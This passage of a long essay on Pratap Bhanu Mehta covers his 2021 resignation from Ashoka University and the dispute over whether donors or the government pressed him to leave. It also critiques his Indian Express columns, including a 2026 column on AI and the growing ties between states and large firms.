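In the evening about 1,400 people joined an online town hall with Sarkar, according to Vincent. The founders declined to attend. Sarkar said that the trustees had not asked Mehta to leave and that she had no part in their talks with him, Scroll.in reported. She promised to do everything she could to keep him. The Quint reported that she also denied knowing of any meeting with the trustees, although Mehta had mentioned one in his letter to her three days earlier. News sites published the letter that night, and students who had heard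 her call his reasons personal were angry. The Week's *Clear that my association is a political liability* reports that Sarkar said she had held back an official statement because she still hoped he would change his mind.

Mehta's account makes this hard to believe. He told the faculty that the university had accepted his resignation "immediately after submission", which suggests that any effort to keep him came late.

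Support from abroad followed on Friday 19 March. The Wire's *A Dangerous Attack on Academic Freedom* reproduces an open letter from more than 170 academics, including the philosophers Charles Taylor and Martha Nussbaum, and Michael Sandel, who was on the jury that gave Mehta the Infosys Prize. The signatories wrote that the trustees had "all but forced his resignation" under political pressure, but gave no evidence beyond Mehta's own letter. Raghuram Rajan, the former central bank governor, wrote that the founders had "bartered away" Ashoka's soul, according to The Quint.

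In a letter dated 20 March, which Ashoka University published, Mukherjee said the founders had never interfered with academic freedom and that teachers had always chosen their own courses and research. On 21 March he, Sarkar and Dhawan issued a *Joint Statement* with Mehta and Subramanian. The university's leaders expressed deep regret and admitted "some lapses in institutional processes", without saying what they were. The two professors described themselves as lifelong friends of the institution. In a separate letter, Dhawan said the trustees had not planned or expected what had happened, according to ThePrint's *There have been lapses, says Ashoka University in joint statement*.

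Students boycotted classes on 22 and 23 March despite the statement. They wanted the founders to acknowledge publicly what Mehta had written, offer him his job back unconditionally and give up their administrative powers. Mehta asked them to let the matter rest. He told them that the circumstances behind his resignation would not change "for the foreseeable future" and that leaving was the only honourable course.

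Ashoka University's *Board of Trustees’ Statement to the Ashoka Faculty* (2021), issued on the first day of the boycott, promised an ombudsperson by the end of May. The next day, the *Board of Trustees’ Statement to the Ashoka Student Body* (2021) offered an annual town hall with the founders and two meetings a year between student leaders and the Governing Body. It also said the university would need the founders' involvement for at least another two decades. LiveWire's *After Meeting With Trustees, Ashoka University’s Student Government Withdraws Strike* reported that the student government called off its strike on 24 March after Sarkar offered students a non-voting place on the Board of Management.

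### The founders' account and the question of government pressure

The university denied that the government or any official source had applied pressure. It said that the land dispute was over by 2020, and that national law governed four-year degrees, so no special approval for Ashoka was at stake. It also said that Ashoka had nothing to gain from the government's clearance of foreign funds for Plaksha, a proposed university with which it shared a few founders, and that no founder had a commercial interest in Ashoka.

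The dates weaken the student newspaper's story, because Ashoka could not have received a plot it had already bought and settled in exchange for Mehta's departure in March 2021. They do not rule out a wider worry about expansion, since building on the new campus began only in 2021 and needed official permission. TIME's *It Is Dangerous To Speak Up In India Today* quoted an anonymous Ashoka employee with knowledge of the meeting, who said the founders told Mehta that his criticism of the government was threatening the university's planned expansion. The student newspaper took this as independent confirmation of its report. Neither outlet named its source, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the two accounts are.

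Das presents the founders' side most fully. He says he found that the government had applied no pressure, but he doesn't explain how he established this. In his account, the trouble came from donors, many of whom were conservative and disliked Mehta's attacks on Modi. If they stopped giving, Ashoka might have to cut scholarships, raise fees or freeze salaries. According to Das, nobody asked Mehta to resign or stop writing, but Mehta gradually realised that he had become a liability and left as "an act of integrity". Dhawan was sad and relieved. Das is a donor and admires both men, so he is hardly neutral, but he concedes that Mehta's columns had become a problem for the people who funded the university. Majumdar's remark about unhappy donors supports this.

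No document or named witness has shown that an official told Ashoka to remove Mehta. Mehta does not claim this in his letter, where he refers to the risks the founders perceived and to "the prevailing atmosphere". The Intelligence Bureau note, if ThePrint described it correctly, is evidence that the government was watching him in 2019, but not that it intervened in 2021. The university's denial and Mehta's letter can both be true if the founders or their donors acted out of fear of what the government might do.

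The trustees would still have a difficulty, because they told the faculty that the founders had never interfered in academic life, which they defined to include professors' freedom to write what they liked where they liked. In their published denials, they do not dispute that the meeting took place or that they discussed Mehta's columns there. A professor who learns from his university's funders that his articles endanger it is under pressure to stop or leave, even if nobody orders him to. Majumdar told Times Higher Education that he had been free to publish as he wished, including about the two resignations.

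Ashoka had faced similar trouble before Mehta arrived, when a faculty member and two administrators left after signing a petition condemning violence in Kashmir. The founders kept control of the Governing Body afterwards, although Ashoka University has announced that Sinha replaced Dhawan as chairman of the trustees. Tensions returned in 2025, when police arrested Ali Khan Mahmudabad, who taught political science there, over social media posts. Bikhchandani wrote that the university was becoming a headache for him and the other founders, according to Open Magazine's *Ashoka University founder Bikhchandani takes on India’s intellectual Left*. Yogendra Yadav, Mehta's opponent in the 2006 debate on quotas, replied that a liberal arts university cannot do its job without actively engaging with the questions of its time.

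### Posts since 2021

Mehta has not returned to Ashoka. St John's College, Oxford, lists him as Laurance S. Rockefeller Visiting Professor for Distinguished Teaching at Princeton and as a senior fellow at CPR. The college's profile is undated, but CPR still listed him in March 2025.

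## The Indian Express columns

Mehta wrote for The Indian Express, a national English-language daily, while he ran CPR and then Ashoka, and he has continued to write for it since leaving both. He was already a regular newspaper columnist in his JNU years, and his work in the Express goes back at least to the open letter of May 2006. By 2021 he was a contributing editor, a title newspapers usually give to a regular outside writer. PEN America's *Resignation of Two Professors Highlights Growing Academic Freedom Crisis in India* used that title and described him as known for "scathing criticism" of the Modi government. He signs his columns, unlike the editorials, which give the paper's own view.

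In 2021 The Federal, an Indian news site, described Mehta's column as weekly. He now seems to write about twice a month. The aggregator site QOSHE has a list of his columns, with 12 headlines that name him from mid-June 2025 to mid-April 2026 and several more pieces that are probably his. Their subjects include free speech, Indian foreign policy, Gandhi, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and the Epstein files. The list also includes other people's work, such as a column by Yogendra Yadav and unsigned editorials on interest rates and voter rolls. "Take a bow, AI", from October 2025, appears to be another unsigned editorial, so it is not evidence of Mehta's views on AI.

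### From the UPA to Modi

In the UPA years, as in his 2006 letter, Mehta criticised India's governing class as a whole more than any one party. He began his 2012 essay on inequality by citing the American political scientist Myron Weiner, who wrote in 1962 that the principle of equality was having a revolutionary effect on Indian life. Mehta found "revolutionary" an extravagant word for a country whose inequalities were still obscene five decades later, though he acknowledged that the judgment depends on where one starts measuring.

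Under Modi he continued to write about courts, religion and the constitution. In August 2017, a few weeks after he became vice-chancellor of Ashoka, the Supreme Court struck down triple talaq, which let Muslim men divorce their wives instantly. His Express column the next day was headlined "Small step, no giant leap". That October he wrote about the Lingayats, a religious community centred in Karnataka, and their demand for recognition as a minority separate from Hindus.

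His tone was harsher by the following summer. In *The Age of Cretinism*, an essay for Open magazine in August 2018, he proposed "cretinism", both moral and political, as the word for the times. He thought the historian Alan Bullock might have coined "moral cretinism" in his biography of Hitler. Mehta was still vice-chancellor of Ashoka when he published the essay, which helps explain why his writing worried some of the university's donors.

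After the 2021 resignation, Yadav tried to explain in The Tribune, another English-language daily, why a government should be nervous about "a highbrow political scientist" who writes only in English, turns down television and keeps away from parties and movements. In Yadav's view, the columns hurt because Mehta gave Modi every benefit of the doubt and then criticised him for incompetence as well as ideology. Mehta also tested the government's nationalist claims against its record on national security, which made him harder for the BJP to dismiss than an opponent who rejected nationalism outright.

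Mehta criticised the government more broadly in a video interview with the journalist Karan Thapar, seven years into Modi's rule. According to the introduction to the transcript, *Damage to Indian Democracy Under Modi Is Lasting*, he accused the government of helping communal forces to poison relations between religious groups for electoral gain. He also said that the media and the judiciary had "caved in" when they should have held the executive to account. In 2006 his complaint had been that UPA ministers were imposing one policy on institutions that ought to choose their own.

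The headline of his column of 12 December 2025 goes further: "Party-state is marching into public universities. There is no one to say no". In a party-state, the ruling party and the government have merged. Mehta also uses the term for China in his column on AI two months later. IASPoint's *Crisis of India's Public Universities*, a briefing for civil service examination candidates dated the following day, does not name Mehta but covers the same subject as his December column. It describes a Hindu nationalist student organisation, the ABVP, that many people believe can veto campus events, and lecturers who must submit papers months ahead for ideological vetting. It also traces part of the decline to the UPA's second term, when the government centralised control of universities in the name of reform, and notes that student bodies tied to other parties once dominated campuses in West Bengal.

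Taken literally, "party-state" is too strong for India as a whole. The BJP lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election and governs with allies, and other parties run several large states. The term fits better inside a public university, where the government has a large say in who becomes vice-chancellor and a change of government may be years away.

In *The University and Its Discontents* (2026), a paper for a conference that Oxford's Bonavero Institute of Human Rights hosted in September 2025, Mehta compares India with the United States. Universities in both countries face trouble over funding, a changing economy and new ways of producing knowledge, but he thinks their crisis increasingly mirrors that of democracy. He had worked at both public and private universities in India, and he finds it striking that in both countries the distinction has not been a good guide to how a university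 would fare.

### AI and state-capital relations

Several of his columns in 2026 are about concentrated power. The one on artificial intelligence, *As we contemplate possibilities of AI, it is wreaking enduring transformations*, appeared on 21 February, in the month India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi. It is mainly about state-capital relations, or how governments and large firms depend on, restrain or help each other. Mehta starts by asking why so many countries turned against globalisation.

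The familiar answer is that trade made countries richer overall, but governments did not compensate the people who lost by it. Factory jobs disappeared, wages stagnated, inequality rose and many people feared cultural displacement. On this view, governments can repair the damage by rebuilding the welfare state, and their relations with business need not change much.

Mehta offers an alternative explanation that he calls "more conspiratorial". He argues that inequality and cultural resentment have always accompanied capitalism, so they cannot be the main reason the open economic order broke down when it did. He attributes the breakdown to a change in the interests of large firms. Technology, culminating in AI, has made open borders less valuable to them and a close relationship with a powerful state more valuable.

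He first describes the mobility that firms used to want. A manufacturer could divide production among countries, move to wherever wages were lower, and threaten to leave if a union or government asked for too much. Governments therefore had to accommodate markets. Mehta borrows from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who studied how markets escape social control and how societies try to restore it.

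Mehta thinks AI weakens this threat of exit because AI depends on expensive things that stay where they are. The most advanced systems need data centres, chip factories, large supplies of electricity and scarce specialists. He names Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and compares them with the infrastructure monopolies of the early twentieth century. Once such a firm has built a data centre in a country, the firm is tied to that country's power grid and laws.

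His next reason concerns prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices carry information scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no central planner could collect. Mehta writes that with AI, "information becomes price". A company with enough data can charge each customer a different amount, predict what people will do and constantly reassess risks. The market then looks less like a process of discovery and more like administration by computer. A firm can do this on a large scale only if the state legally permits it to gather and use the data. The state gains too, because it can use the systems that track consumers to monitor citizens.

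The last reason is rivalry between states. Governments that once competed for access to markets now compete for control of semiconductors, rare earth minerals, cloud computing and the large AI models that other products run on. Mehta sees the result most clearly in China, where the party has long directed strategic industries. He thinks the United States is moving the same way through export controls, subsidies for chip makers and security reviews of technology deals. The two governments describe their policies differently, but both seek dominance by working with big firms. He concludes that these firms are happy to help states gain social control, and so to align with authoritarianism.

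Mehta offers two pieces of indirect evidence. First, populist movements talk about the nation but redistribute little, which suggests to him that nationalism is a cover for cooperation between political and business elites. Second, libertarian hopes once common in the technology industry, for currencies beyond state control and networks without hierarchy, have faded. He thinks the state and capital are embedding themselves in each other, whereas many people had hoped that society would bring markets back under its control.

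For India and much of Europe, this means the choice between heavy and light regulation matters less than whether the state and domestic firms can together reach the scale needed to compete. Mehta doesn't expect such an alliance to calm public anger, since it would concentrate power and might add to financial instability. He also doubts that promises to save a national civilisation through technology can give people the sense of meaning that populists claimed to restore.

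Near the end, Mehta concedes that his interpretation "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation". He grants that labour still matters, ordinary markets will survive and countries still depend on one another. He leaves open which explanation of the backlash will last.

The timing is the weakest part of the argument. Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States first elected Donald Trump in 2016, years before the boom in AI data centres. Mehta writes of technological change "culminating" in AI, which partly answers this objection, because the big technology firms were already collecting data and building server farms. But in 2016 those firms still profited greatly from open markets. AI explains why governments and firms have drawn closer in the 2020s better than it explains why voters rebelled in the 2010s. The distributional account still explains the voters'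 revolt better.

Fixed assets do not lead to an alliance by themselves either. A firm that cannot move its data centre is easier to tax and regulate, so a government might use that advantage to restrain the firm. The government will hesitate if it fears losing a technological race to another country. Most of the argument therefore depends on rivalry between states. If that rivalry eased, the same immovable infrastructure could strengthen democratic control over business.

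Firms also keep some power of exit because they choose where to build. India's February 2026 budget gave foreign companies a tax holiday until 2047 on global cloud services run from Indian data centres, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* from ISAS, a research institute in Singapore. By offering two decades of tax relief, the government is still competing for mobile capital. Large Indian companies, including Reliance Industries, also said at the summit that they were ready to invest, which fits Mehta's picture of the state and domestic business working together.

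Hardeep Singh Puri, a BJP politician who has served as a minister under Modi, defended this policy five days after Mehta's column appeared. In *From Panini to the AI stack* (2026), he listed the tax holiday, a 1.1 billion dollar venture fund for AI and advanced manufacturing, and a programme worth more than 340 billion rupees to secure lithium, cobalt and rare earths. He wrote that these measures build national capability but matter only if the benefits reach people. He and Mehta largely agree about what the state is doing, but Puri judges it by whether citizens receive useful services, while Mehta also asks who could restrain the state and the firms that supply those services.

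Conflicts between governments and AI companies are harder to fit into Mehta's account. Areena Arora's *How far should governments go in using AI?* recounts how the Pentagon wanted the American company Anthropic to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company refused. That is direct evidence against the claim that big capital is happy to help states gain social control, at least as a general rule. Even the export controls that Mehta cites create conflict between governments and companies, because they forbid chip makers to sell to willing customers abroad.

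Both cases support a narrower version of his argument. The companies could not simply leave, and the government had contracts or export licences to use against them. AI seems to be binding large firms more closely to states, but Mehta's word "fuse" does not convey that the firms may be reluctant partners and that the state may treat them as suppliers to discipline.

### Oligarchy, Adam Smith and war

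The AI column is also hard to reconcile with "Equality is not the enemy of growth – oligarchy is", which he had published five weeks earlier. Vision IAS's *Equality is not the enemy of growth* (2026), a summary for examination candidates, presents that earlier column as a reply to four common objections to discussing equality in India.

One objection is that poverty matters and inequality is a distraction. But the same rate of growth lifts fewer people out of poverty when most of the gains go to the top, and unequal societies spend too little on health and education. Another objection is that equality discourages entrepreneurs. But rich incumbents can bend regulation against newcomers, and few people will risk starting a business if failure would ruin them. Talented people also move into fields where profits come from political favour rather than invention. A third objection is that equality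 means more bureaucracy. The column's reply is that basic services for everyone leave officials less discretion than schemes that select their recipients. The last objection is that egalitarians simply resent the rich. According to the summary, people resent wealth less for itself than for the power it buys over their political lives.

Mehta's 2012 essay was largely about what inequality does to self-esteem and trust. In 2026 he makes a more practical argument, meant to persuade readers who care mainly about growth. He overstates his case when he suggests that high inequality is more likely to impede a modern economy than sustain it, since China and India both grew fast for decades while inequality rose. His argument about political capture is stronger, because a country can grow quickly for years while a few firms secure advantages that later block their rivals.

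If that is right, India would need large domestic firms working closely with the state to compete in AI, and those are the conditions in which an oligarchy can form. Mehta warns of oligarchy in January and names the need for scale in February, but in the AI column he does not say how India could achieve scale without oligarchy.

Mehta, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Adam Smith, published *Revisiting 'The Wealth of Nations' and its abiding suspicion of concentrated power* on 9 March 2026, the 250th anniversary of Smith's book. In it he disputes the popular image of Smith as a prophet of laissez-faire. Smith attacked mercantilism, the system of trade restrictions and colonial monopolies, because it showed how private interests capture a state. He favoured free trade as a way to discipline concentrated economic power. Protection appeals to national pride, but it also entrenches monopolies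 and makes consumers pay for them.

Mehta reads Smith's best-known passage in the same spirit, as a point about independence. Smith writes that we expect our dinner from the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest, and that only a beggar chooses to depend chiefly on other people's benevolence. In Mehta's reading, buyers and sellers can meet as equals, whereas someone who relies on favours has a superior. He thinks such equality is hard to imagine unless wealth is fairly widely spread. He also recalls Smith's warnings that poverty makes people invisible and that extreme specialisation can stunt the mind, which Smith proposed to remedy with public education.

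Mehta does not mention AI in the anniversary column, but the alliance of states and technology firms he described in February looks much like mercantilism. Smith's remedy of opening trade would be difficult now if governments regard chips and AI models as matters of national security, and it would do little about a firm that already dominates the open market. Wider ownership and universal public services, which the January column favours, would not depend on other countries' trade policy.

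The Iran war led him to write about how public opinion fails to restrain military power. In *Democracy has already lost the war* (1 April 2026), Mehta cites a Pew poll in which 61 percent of Americans disapproved of the war. He finds this more alarming than reassuring, because the disapproval had so little effect. Most of the public in a democracy can object to a policy and still feel powerless to stop it. He blames thin coverage of the war's consequences, a fragmented media that gives people an illusion of knowledge, and official phrases such as "capabilities degraded" that hide what weapons do.

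### Critics

Mehta's best-known critics on the left object to his views on caste. Yadav wrote in 2021 that those views annoyed most of his friends, and that he had disagreed with Mehta about them in public. He still thought Mehta showed courage in being willing to take an unpopular position. He was also disappointed that Mehta writes only in English, which most Indians do not read, a limit for a columnist concerned with democratic citizenship. Jayati Ghosh had also opposed Mehta over quotas in 2006, the year of his published exchange with Yadav.

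Of Mehta's opponents on the right, the conservative Ashoka donors whom Gurcharan Das described had the clearest practical effect. Mehta gave up his professorship but continued to write the column.
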